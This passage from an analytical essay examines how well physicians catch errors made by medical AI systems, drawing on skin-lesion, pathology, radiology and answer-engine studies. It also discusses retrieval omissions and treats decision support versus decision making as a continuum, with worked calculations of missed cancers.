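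The 85.6% rate at which dermatologists resisted wrong advice covers only cases in which their initial answer was right, so it isn't the share of all the system's errors that they caught. Küper and colleagues' counts cover all 1,115 wrong outputs.

| First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 487 | 82 |
| Wrong | 3 | 543 |

The dermatologists therefore caught 490 of the system's 1,115 errors, or 44%. Of the 625 errors they missed, they had already made 543 themselves before they saw the advice. In the other 82 cases, or 13%, they gave up a correct answer because of the advice. Automation bias therefore explains only a small part of the missed errors in this experiment.

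The researchers chose the five images at random, but they happened to be hard. Without help, the dermatologists got 51% of them right, compared with 67% of the others. A real program's errors are even less likely to be spread evenly across easy and hard cases, because it tends to fail on unusual or ambiguous lesions, which are also difficult for people.

A trial in another specialty shows how strong this overlap can be. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI in a randomised crossover design. The AI was wrong in about 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologists reached the correct diagnosis in 26 of these (22%) and made the same error as the AI in 93. In 81 of the 93, they had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the AI had led them away from a correct diagnosis.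 By comparison, they were wrong without the AI and correct with it in 477 readings. The AI clearly helped the pathologists overall, even though they were poor at catching its errors.

Errors that the physician and the system share may also become harder to correct later. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI in self-diagnosis, describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample. When the AI's recommendation matched a pathologist's wrong estimate, it reinforced the mistake, an effect known as false confirmation. Similarly, a dermatologist who thinks a mole is probably harmless might drop their remaining doubts when the program agrees.

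Physicians who are told to trust their own judgement will still miss errors of this kind, because their judgement is wrong too. They need evidence that the classifier did not have, such as the patient's report that the mole has grown, a comparison with the patient's other moles, or a second photograph three months later. A dermatologist who re-examines only the picture the classifier assessed goes without much of this evidence.

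### What changes the catch rate

A clinic can choose whether the physician sees the AI's output immediately or only after recording her own opinion. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two arrangements with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Those who saw the output immediately reported 71% of the findings that the AI flagged. Those who had to record their own opinion first reported 65%, and they revised only 5% of their answers that differed from the AI's.

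Judging first seemed to help when the AI was wrong and to hurt when it was right. On findings about which experts usually agree, radiologists who judged first were correct 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others, and 94% of the time when it was right, compared with 96%. These differences are small, and the groups had only eight and eleven members. The order made almost no difference for findings that needed urgent treatment, perhaps because the radiologists looked more carefully for those anyway.

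Recording an opinion first did not slow the radiologists down, which removes one practical objection. It also gives the clinic a record of what the physician thought before she saw the output, which shows whether she agreed with the program or merely accepted its answer. But the GPs in Micocci and colleagues' study also judged first, and many still abandoned correct answers.

There is little evidence so far that explanations help physicians recognise a system's errors. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) built a program that named the features supporting its diagnosis and outlined them on the image. In three phases, 116 clinicians distinguished melanomas from ordinary moles. Their accuracy was 66.2% without help, 72.3% with the program's diagnosis, and 73.2% with both its diagnosis and its explanation.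 The increase after adding the explanation could easily be due to chance.

The explanations did make clinicians more confident and more trusting. When the program was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time without an explanation and 67.9% with one. There were only two possible diagnoses, so they caught about 37% and 32% of its errors, respectively. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that explanations help clinicians catch errors. An explanation can identify a real feature of a mole even when the diagnosis based on it is wrong.

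Explanations may be more useful for teaching. Tschandl and colleagues noticed that their network gave weight to the skin around a lesion when it recognised actinic keratoses, which are precancerous patches of sun-damaged skin. They taught medical students to look for sun damage there, and the share of these lesions that the students diagnosed correctly rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. Someone who has learned this can apply it without the program, so she might notice when the program makes an error that she would otherwise have made too.

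Experience generally makes physicians less likely to follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Even they accepted many errors that they could probably have recognised alone.

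The effect of time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct first assessment after wrong advice in 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting mistakes worse. In the experiment on false confirmation, time pressure weakened the effect. Neither result shows that hurried checks are safe, since a rushed physician may not look at the case at all.

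How much work a correction takes probably matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work. The same could happen to a dermatologist who has to write a justification only when she overrules the system, although the people in the experiment were not physicians making diagnoses.

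Finally, errors in a clinic are much rarer than in most experiments. The AI was wrong on 5 of the 24 images shown to dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study, and on 12 of the 40 mammograms shown to radiologists in Dratsch's. In the invented example of 1,000 referred moles, only 4 of the 739 that the classifier cleared were melanomas. A dermatologist reviewing 40 cleared moles a day would see a missed melanoma every four or five working days. She might well look less carefully after a week without finding one, but none of these experiments on skin images tested such a low error rate.

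### Whether the pair outperforms either alone

Even a high catch rate does not guarantee that review improves the results, because a physician can also change a correct output to a wrong one. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the physician changes to wrong results. After review, the share of wrong results is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*.

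Review reduces the number of errors only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists corrected 490 wrong outputs but gave wrong final answers in 1,251 cases where the AI's advice was correct. The AI alone was right in 79% of cases, and the dermatologists with its help were right in 65%.

When errors are rare, even a small *w* can outweigh a good catch rate. Suppose the dermatologist reviewing the 739 cleared moles finds two of the four melanomas and recalls patients for 10% of the 735 harmless moles. She creates about 37 needless appointments for each melanoma she finds, so her review does more good than harm only if the clinic considers a missed melanoma more than about 37 times as bad as a needless appointment. DERM's second readers overturned about 40% of the discharges they checked, though some of those patients needed care for other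 reasons.

The following table compares physicians, AI and the two together in four studies of skin lesions.

| Study | Task | Physicians alone | AI alone | Physicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and colleagues | Seven diagnoses, online | 63.6% | 77.7% | 77.0% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Melanoma or mole, online | 66.2% | 81% | 72.3% |
| Küper and colleagues | Benign or malignant, online | 64% | 79% | 65% |
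| Winkler and colleagues | Melanoma or not, in clinics | 78.2% | 85.3% | 91.9% |

In all four studies, physicians did better with AI than without it. Winkler's was the only one in which physicians with AI clearly outperformed the AI alone. The studies measure accuracy in different ways, so the figures are comparable only within a row. For Tschandl and colleagues, even that comparison is rough, because the AI's figure comes from a separate test. The figures for Chanda and Winkler are averages of sensitivity and specificity.

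In Winkler's study, the assisted dermatologists found all 38 melanomas, with a specificity of 83.7%. In the text of their meta-analysis, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues give the dermatologists' sensitivity as 91.9%, but this is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The counts in their figure show a sensitivity of 100%. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, another meta-analysis, also gives 100%.

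This is the best result for decision support in melanoma detection. The AI alone missed seven of the melanomas and the dermatologists alone missed six, but together they missed none, so the dermatologists caught all seven that the AI missed. With only seven cases, though, the true catch rate could be as low as about 60%. The AI alone also had fewer false alarms. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues found a second prospective study of assisted dermatologists but left it out of this comparison because it reported neither sensitivity nor specificity. According to the other meta-analysis, the evidence is insufficient for a practical recommendation.

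Research on people working with AI in general gives less reason for optimism. Berger and colleagues found that people could not distinguish well enough between correct and incorrect advice, and also followed advice too rarely. They cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in support of the view that AI advice tends to improve people's decisions, but add that it is still largely unknown when a person and an AI system together outperform either one alone.

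Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI system assess each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. A physician judges every case and can stop an output by disagreeing with it, so a clinic working this way would still be using the AI for decision support. The researchers simulated the arrangement by recombining answers from the ten datasets, which include data from Chanda and colleagues' experiment. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

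The arrangement improved accuracy by making better use of the AI's correct outputs, not by catching more of its errors. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the second person chose the AI's answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, since people and the AI often made the same mistake. In cases the AI got wrong, the arrangement was correct about 12 percentage points less often than people who received advice, and it was more accurate overall only because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. A clinic that cares mainly about missed melanomas might therefore prefer an arrangement that is less accurate overall but catches more of them.

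The arrangement also needs more staff, because the second person has to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Part of its advantage may come from having two people instead of one. Berger and colleagues suggest that a hospital with too few dermatologists could have a junior doctor judge first and call on a senior dermatologist only for disagreements.

### From image quizzes to clinics

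Most of this evidence comes from people looking at pictures on a screen, and they may not behave the same way in a clinic. One reason is that melanomas are more common in the tests. In online tests such as the one in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, each batch of ten images contains two melanomas, compared with perhaps two in a hundred urgent referrals in England. Someone who expects to see a melanoma in every batch is likely to look harder for one than a dermatologist in routine practice.

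A mistake in a quiz also harms nobody, so a physician may follow the AI out of curiosity, a risk she would not take with a patient. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey in which 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to biopsy a lesion they thought benign if AI suggested it was malignant. 73% said they would be no less likely to biopsy a lesion they suspected was cancer if AI suggested it was benign. If they act as they say, they should catch many of the AI's errors when it calls a cancer benign and the mole already worries them, but few when it calls a benign mole malignant.

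However, physicians may not do what they say they would. Tschandl and colleagues asked 11 dermatologists to reconsider suspicious cases that they had managed in person, without telling them that these were their own patients. When shown the network's probabilities, they switched from excision to monitoring in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, and the researchers saw no increase in such switches for malignant ones. So dermatologists do sometimes accept a reassuring result from a program, at least when their decision no longer affects whether the patient has the operation.

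Outputs in clinics can also be harder to interpret than those in experiments. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* followed the first 1,230 lesions that specialist clinics saw after an AI assessment. The program had a high sensitivity for skin cancer, but its diagnosis matched the pathologist's in only 28.6% of cases. Poorer photographs may be one reason. The program may also, like DERM, report melanoma even when a harmless diagnosis is more likely. Dermatologists who use such a program will overrule its diagnoses every day, and may find it harder to recognise the occasional warning they should take seriously.

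On the other hand, a physician who sees the patient in person has evidence that a photograph does not show, which should help her catch errors that both she and the program would make from the photograph alone. The experiments could therefore underestimate how often physicians catch the program's errors, as well as overestimate it.

Clinics cannot easily use their own records to measure how often physicians catch the melanomas that a program misses, because they would also need to count the melanomas that both missed. NICE's assessors estimated that review finds about three in five of the cancers DERM misses. To test that estimate, a hospital would have to follow up the patients whom both DERM and the second reader had cleared until even a slow-growing melanoma would have become apparent.

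## Medical information retrieval and the results never shown

Information retrieval means finding and ranking documents, images or passages in answer to a query. When a dermatologist asks a program to search the medical literature, she sees only what the search returns. She can re-examine a mole that has been cleared, but she cannot read what the search left out. Retrieval is therefore a less clear case of decision support than it appears, even though the program recommends nothing about the patient and the physician decides after reading the results.

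### How a search works

Suppose a dermatologist has a patient who had a melanoma removed three years ago and now needs an immune-suppressing drug for severe psoriasis. The dermatologist wants to know whether the drug could bring the melanoma back. Suppose also that only one paper has studied patients like this.

The search depends on an index, a catalogue of a document collection that a computer can look through quickly. No query can find a paper outside that collection. The simplest index lists every word with the documents that contain it. When the dermatologist types her query, the program scores how well each document matches it. Older programs count shared words and give rare words more weight, so that "psoriasis" counts for more than "patient". Many newer ones turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and look for documents whose numbers are close to the query's. This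 can match texts that use different words for the same thing. The program then ranks the documents by score. The last step is the cut-off, the point in the ranking where the program stops showing results or she stops reading.

The program ranks the one relevant paper 40th because the paper uses the drug's chemical name and calls the melanoma a "prior malignancy". The dermatologist reads only the first ten papers, so does not see it.

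Recall is the share of all relevant documents that rank above the cut-off. Precision is the share of documents above the cut-off that are relevant. Recall corresponds to a classifier's sensitivity, and precision to its positive predictive value.

| Rank of the relevant paper | Papers read | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40th | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 40th | 40 | 100% | 2.5% |
| 10th | 10 | 100% | 10% |

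Reading on to the 40th paper is like lowering a classifier's threshold. The dermatologist would read 30 more papers, 29 of them useless, to find the one she needs. A better ranking would put that paper nearer the top and spare her the extra reading.

She can judge precision as she reads, because she sees which papers are irrelevant, but she can't work out recall without knowing how many relevant papers the search missed. A search that finds nothing useful may at least make her suspicious. It would be worse if the first ten results included three of the five relevant papers, and all three reported that the drug was safe. Precision would be 30% and recall 60%, and nothing on the screen would suggest that the other two papers had found more recurrences.

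### The argument from omission

The argument for calling this decision making is that the program determines what it shows the physician, and she can re-examine only what it shows. When it leaves something out, that choice therefore takes effect without re-examination. The same happens when DERM is used autonomously. A paper among the first ten is like a mole that DERM flags for a dermatologist to examine, and the 40th paper is like a mole that DERM clears.

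When a search omits a paper, however, the physician still decides about the patient, whereas a patient whose mole DERM clears goes home. The search program determines only what evidence the physician considers. The omission does no harm if the missing paper would not have changed her mind. If it would have, she still makes the decision herself, but without that evidence. The same search can therefore be decision support for the choice of treatment and decision making for the selection of evidence.

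The second premise is also only partly true of an ordinary list of results. The program sets the order, but the dermatologist chooses where to stop and can scroll down to the 40th paper. In practice, she stops at ten because the later papers are ranked as less important, and she has no more reviewed the 40th paper than a dermatologist reviews a cleared case she signs without opening. If a program returns only ten results, she can't choose to read further.

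### Searching again, prior knowledge and textbooks

The dermatologist can search again, and adding the drug's chemical name may move the paper up to third place. But she will do this only if she suspects that something is missing, and ten plausible papers give her little reason to. She is also short of time. *Protocol for the Quick Clinical study* cites research in which clinicians pursued answers to only about 30% to 55% of the questions that came up with patients. They presumably search even less often for a second answer to a question that seems settled.

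She may also notice a gap from her own knowledge. A dermatologist who heard about the paper at a conference will see that it isn't on the list. This works best in a physician's own field, and many searches are outside it. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* describes a study in *JAMA* of 271 million queries to OpenEvidence, an American service that answers clinicians' questions. About 70% of surgeons' queries were about non-surgical topics, and 73% of anaesthesiologists' were about topics outside anaesthesiology. Physicians often use the service where they are least able to notice what is missing. Within their own specialty, they mostly looked for studies and guidelines, and even a specialist may not know about a recent study.

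The comparison with a textbook is harder to answer. An editor leaves out most published research, readers cannot re-examine what the editor rejected, and nobody says that the book makes decisions. One difference is that physicians usually write and edit medical textbooks, so someone qualified has considered what belongs in them. Every reader also has the same book, so a colleague or reviewer can point out a gap and the next edition can fill it. A search program makes a new list for each query, and perhaps nobody else will see the list in which the paper came 40th.

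These differences make a program's omissions harder to discover, but not necessarily more numerous. A textbook that went to press before the paper appeared is certain to omit it. The argument from omission therefore shows that the program makes choices no physician reviews, but not that physicians would be better informed without it.

### What each form of result lets the physician check

A search can return more than a list of papers. The form of the result affects how much a physician can check.

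| Result | What she can check | What she cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked documents | What each paper says, and papers further down if she reads on | Whether the index lacks a relevant paper |
| Ranked diagnoses | Whether each listed disease fits the patient | Why a disease is not on the list |
| Similar images with known diagnoses | Whether the patient's lesion really resembles them | Whether other images would have resembled it more |
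| Written answer with citations | Whether the cited passages support the answer | What the program found but did not cite |

Ranked documents give the physician the most to check, but also the most work. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* summarises two experiments from when clinicians had to read the results themselves. In one, McKibbon and colleagues gave 23 clinicians 46 questions in total. The clinicians spent an average of 13 minutes on each question, and the number of correct answers rose from 18 to 19. Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling (2005) found a larger improvement. According to *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design*, their participants were 44 doctors and 31 senior nurses in New South Wales. They had up to ten minutes for each of eight questions, such as whether to insert ear tubes in a child with normal hearing. Westbrook and her colleagues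 also counted correct answers that became wrong after a search. That can happen even if every document is genuine, because a clinician may misread one or see an unrepresentative few.

A later study, *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches*, compared ordinary searches of PubMed, the main public database of medical papers, with its Clinical Queries search. The study found no difference in correct answers, but it included fewer searches than planned, and its participants were probably already skilled at searching. These experiments are now outdated, since many physicians no longer read through lists of papers.

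### Ranked diagnoses in Dermtrainer

Dermtrainer, an Austrian program for GPs, retrieves diseases instead of documents. *Dermtrainer* (Salzer, Ciabattoni and colleagues, 2019) explains the program's ranking in unusual detail. In seven steps, a GP enters what she sees, including the number, position, shape and colour of the lesions. The program compares her entries with a database of 620 skin diseases.

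It first excludes diseases that are incompatible with the findings, which usually leaves fewer than a hundred. It then scores the rest with a method known as naive Bayes, which treats the findings as independent of one another. For a disease *d* and findings *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the score is

rank(*d*) = P(*s*₁ | *d*) × … × P(*s*ₙ | *d*) × P(*d*),

where P(*s* | *d*) is the probability of a finding in someone with the disease, and P(*d*) is how common the disease is. Nobody has measured most of these probabilities, so dermatologists estimated them. A finding that occurs with the disease counts as 1, an unlikely one as 0.02, and one that never occurs as 0.001 or 0. Disease frequencies range from one in ten million to one in a hundred.

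Suppose a common disease, with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, fits all the GP's findings except one that is unlikely. Ignoring an adjustment for groups of related findings, its score is 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.00002. An uncommon disease, with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, that fits every finding scores 0.00001, half as much. To avoid losing uncommon diseases that fit well, Dermtrainer also calculates a similarity score that ignores frequency, and uses both scores to choose which diseases to display. It does not show diseases below a fixed threshold.

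In an early version of the program, a single mistake by the user could eliminate the right disease. A value of 0 removes a disease completely, whatever the other findings, and when Salzer and colleagues tested the program, non-specialists judged some findings differently from the dermatologists who had built the database. The team therefore restricted exclusion to findings that are hard to mistake, such as whether there is one lesion or several. For other findings, "never" now counts as 0.001, so the disease stays in the ranking with a heavy penalty. A GP who misjudges the shape of a lesion may still push the right diagnosis below the threshold, and will then see only a list of other diseases.

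Dermtrainer lists the diseases in order but hides their scores because users might mistake them for real probabilities. That is sensible, but the GP cannot tell whether the last disease on the list was far ahead of the first one left off or almost level with it. Quick Medical Reference partly made up for this kind of omission by letting physicians ask about a diagnosis of their own, but they had to think of the disease first. When Salzer and colleagues described Dermtrainer, they had tested it only on past cases and fictional patients, so its effect on real diagnoses remained unknown.

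### Similar images as evidence

Some programs search for images that resemble a photograph of a lesion. A neural network turns the photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the program shows the stored images with the closest embeddings, together with their confirmed diagnoses. A dermatologist can compare these images with the patient's mole herself and doesn't have to accept a score. But this works only if the right images appear. If the collection contains few melanomas without pigment, the program may show her several harmless pink spots that do resemble the patient's lesion. In Tschandl and colleagues' experiment, retrieved images did not improve accuracy.

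Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, used retrieved images to help physicians verify an AI system's diagnosis. They asked 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, to diagnose 12 chest X-rays each. The physicians had no help with some X-rays and saw only the AI's diagnosis for others. For the rest, they saw the AI's diagnosis with either a map of the image regions behind it or four X-rays that physicians had confirmed as examples of that diagnosis. The researchers chose the X-rays to be diagnosed so that the AI was wrong on a third of them.

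| Help given | Physicians correct when the AI was right | Physicians correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues give 70% as the overall accuracy with the examples, but this figure covers only cases in which the AI was right. Weighted by how often the AI was right and wrong, accuracy was about 55% with the examples, 52% with the diagnosis alone and 38% without help. The examples improved accuracy only slightly over the diagnosis alone, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

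When the AI was wrong, which is when verification matters most, physicians did about as well with the examples as with no help at all. Their accuracy was low largely because these X-rays were hard for everyone. The choice of examples may also matter, because all four showed the diagnosis that the AI had named. If the AI reported fluid around the lungs but the patient had a tumour, the physician saw four cases of fluid and no tumour to compare them with. A program that also retrieved examples of the two or three next most likely diagnoses would give the physician a better chance of noticing the error.

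People outside medicine may be easier to mislead with pictures. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which users of a skin app tended to fixate on the example images it showed them.

### A single answer with citations

A clinical answer engine searches a medical collection, gives the best passages to a language model (a program that generates text), and displays the model's answer with links to its sources. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The physician no longer has to read ten papers, but the engine now selects the evidence.

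CORA, a research system for dermatology, retrieves many more passages than it shows to physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested it on physicians with an index made from 72 European guidelines and one textbook. For each question, CORA retrieves the 50 best-matching passages. A language model checks whether they are sufficient and, if not, rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds in total. A second program re-ranks all the passages found, and the top ten go to the model that writes the answer. This model lists the passages it used. The physicians in the experiment saw five at most, so they never saw at least 45 of the 50 candidates.

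The 46 physicians came from 21 countries and answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain may come from thinking about each question twice.

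The citations affected whom the physicians believed when they and CORA disagreed.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

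Physicians were very good at resisting a wrong answer when its citations looked unconvincing, but 15 of 23 gave up the right answer when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question. The physicians in the study knew they were meant to check the passages and had to rate each one before continuing. Physicians in a clinic don't have to open the sources, so they may check less carefully.

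Few physicians faced a wrong answer, and the researchers did not control which citations looked supportive, so wrong answers with convincing citations may simply have come with harder questions. The published counts still allow an estimate of the catch rate. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 48 of these, the physician had first been right, and 31 kept the right answer. In the other 44, the physician had also been wrong at first, and the cited passages never led to the right answer. The catch rate was therefore 31 in 92, or about a third. As with skin images, the physician had also been wrong in nearly half of the cases that the system got wrong.

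CORA rated its evidence as sufficient for only 45% of its test questions, and Chanda and colleagues used only those questions in the experiment. In everyday use, physicians would often have less evidence to work from. The researchers suggest that systems should warn users when a search has gone badly. Such a warning would give physicians a reason to search again, which a confident answer does not.

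Displaying the cited evidence better would not solve the problem of omission. OpenEvidence (2026) now grades the quality of the studies behind each answer, and argues that this lets every clinician judge the evidence in the open. The grades should help a physician notice when an answer rests on a single weak study. But they cover only the evidence used in the answer, so an answer based on three excellent trials could earn a high grade while omitting a fourth that contradicts them.

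### Trials with wrong answers planted in them

CORA's errors arose naturally, but other researchers have inserted errors on purpose, which allows a randomised comparison. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received a version with deliberate errors in three of the six.

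Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included errors. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. The recommendations contained errors in only half of that group's cases, so if the other half were unaffected, first-choice accuracy fell by about 29 percentage points in the cases with errors. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Twenty hours of training evidently did not protect these physicians, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether the training helped.

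*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a remedy with 72 trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a traffic light for each case based on the average rating from three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The result is promising because a red light directs a physician's attention to the doubtful case. But the researchers had planted the errors themselves, and other models may detect these more easily than errors that language models tend to share.

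Correct advice does not always help much either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial with GPT-4 found a modest benefit.

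A planted error shows the physician something false, which they may be able to recognise. None of these trials removed a relevant source while leaving the rest of the output correct, which would test the argument from omission directly. In a simple experiment with a system like CORA, researchers could delete the decisive passage from the index for half the physicians and count how many notice, search again or lower their confidence.

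### Answer engines in everyday use

Many physicians already rely on these systems. The *JAMA* study described by TechTarget counted 355 active OpenEvidence users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026. The June users averaged 39.5 queries each that month, or nearly two per working day. More than half of physicians' use was for clinical decisions. The company supplied the data, and three of the study's authors work for it. Use seems to have kept growing since June. OpenEvidence reported about 18 million consultations in December 2025, and Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) gives more than 42 million queries for September 2026.

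OpenEvidence's legal notice says the service is not meant for diagnosis or as a substitute for professional judgement, according to Infobae's *La herramienta de IA que muchos médicos estadounidenses están utilizando* (2026). It is therefore designed as decision support for the treatment of patients. The usage figures do not show how often clinicians open the cited papers before they act. Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* reports that the company earns most of its income from advertising to clinicians. This does not necessarily affect which papers an answer cites, but a physician could not tell from the answer if it did.

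Researchers disagree about how good the answers are. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked 149 American physicians to compare answers to 620 real questions without knowing which system had written each answer. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence to three leading general-purpose models on every measure. Its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 percentage points for accuracy and by 39 for the quality of its sources. OpenEvidence provided the questions, which came from its own users, and sent out the surveys.

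A study in *Nature Medicine* reached the opposite conclusion in June 2026. Exame reports that three general-purpose models outperformed OpenEvidence and a rival medical product on 500 knowledge questions, 500 items about clinical criteria and 100 real questions from physicians. According to JMIR, a publisher of digital health research, peer reviewers had objected that general-purpose models may have seen the answers to the published test questions during training. The researchers added the physicians' questions in response. The two studies used different questions and scoring methods, so neither settles which system a physician should use.

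Neither study provides much evidence on whether physicians can check the answers. Feng and colleagues asked which answer was easier to verify, but two-thirds of their physicians were assigned to see the text without its citations, and physicians who judged the same pair agreed on this question hardly more often than by chance. Feng and colleagues also asked which answer was more complete, which comes closer to measuring omission. But a physician comparing two answers can notice a gap only if the other answer fills it or she already knows what is missing. If both systems had ranked the crucial paper 40th, she could have rated both answers as complete.

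## Why the line is a continuum

In the CORA experiment, physicians could check only the passages that the program showed them. A melanoma clinic can also check only part of a system's work. Suppose a dermatologist at one clinic re-examines 99 of every 100 moles that a classifier clears, while nobody at a second clinic re-examines any. Under the strict criterion, both clinics use the classifier for decision making, because some clearances take effect without review. Yet a patient whose melanoma the classifier misses is much safer at the first clinic. At a third clinic, a dermatologist looks at every cleared mole for two seconds. That clinic can claim to use the classifier for decision support, but it may well miss more melanomas than the first.

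Cases like these suggest that decision support and decision making are the ends of a range. The argument has three premises:

1. Whether a use counts as decision support or decision making depends on how a physician re-examines the outputs.
2. Re-examination varies by degrees, in at least six respects.
3. The protection it gives patients also varies by degrees, so a slightly weaker review leaves them only slightly less safe.

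If all three are true, a sharp line between decision support and decision making does not mark a sudden change in patients' safety. The third premise is necessary because a sharp category can still be based on a quantity that changes gradually. For example, people age gradually but legally become adults on a particular birthday.

### How re-examination varies

The table gives examples for moles that a classifier has cleared.

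| What varies | Stronger review | Partial review | Weak or no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clearances covered | All | Half | None |
| What the reviewer sees | The patient, through a dermoscope | A dermoscopic photograph and the medical history | Only a score |
| Order of judgement | Her own opinion, then the output | Both together | The output, with a request to confirm it |
| Time allowed | Ten minutes | One minute | Two seconds |
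| What happens if nobody acts | The patient stays on the urgent pathway | A discharge letter goes out after 48 hours | The letter goes out at once |
| When the clinic could reverse a mistake | The next morning | After three months | Only if the patient comes back |

Most of these rows allow many positions in between. For example, a dermatologist can review 73% of clearances, or spend 40 seconds on each. The least gradual row is what happens if nobody acts. A clinic can lengthen the delay before a letter goes out from an hour to a week, but the letter either waits for a signature or goes out unless somebody stops it. When the dermatologist is off sick, patients are kept waiting if the clinic requires her signature and sent home if it relies on her veto.

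How far a clinic can reverse a mistake depends on the procedure and the disease. Removing a harmless mole is permanent. If a clinic discovers after three months that it missed a melanoma, it can recall the patient, but the cancer may have spread by then.

Physicians also differ in how free they are to disagree with a system. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, argue that a physician working with AI needs certain conditions to decide for herself, just as a patient needs to be competent, adequately informed and free to choose. They regard the physician's freedom as a means of serving the patient, so a technology that serves patients better can justify limiting it. On this view, the best way to compare two kinds of review is by patient outcomes, not by how much authority the physician keeps.

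### Counting missed cancers

For a system that clears lesions, the most important result is the number of cancers it sends home. That number depends on the review share *q*, which is the fraction of benign outputs that a physician re-examines, and on her catch rate *c*:

cancers missed = cancers × (1 − sensitivity) × (1 − *q* × *c*).

The first two terms give the number of cancers the system clears. The physician re-examines a fraction *q* of these and catches a fraction *c* of those, so she catches a fraction *q* × *c* of the cancers the system clears.

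A hypothetical clinic assesses 10,000 lesions, of which 600 are cancers. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%, so it clears 30 cancers and 6,580 harmless lesions. Reviewers overturn 40% of the discharges they check, the lower end of the range that NICE gives for DERM.

| Review of cleared lesions | *q* | *c* | Cancers missed | Discharges overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
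| None | 0 | – | 30 | 0 |
| All, carefully | 1 | 0.6 | 12 | about 2,640 |
| Half, carefully | 0.5 | 0.6 | 21 | about 1,320 |
| All, hastily | 1 | 0.2 | 24 | about 2,640 |

The catch rate of 0.6 follows from the NICE assessors' estimate for DERM. The rate of 0.2 is invented but plausible, since pathologists in the lung pathology trial corrected 22% of the AI's errors.

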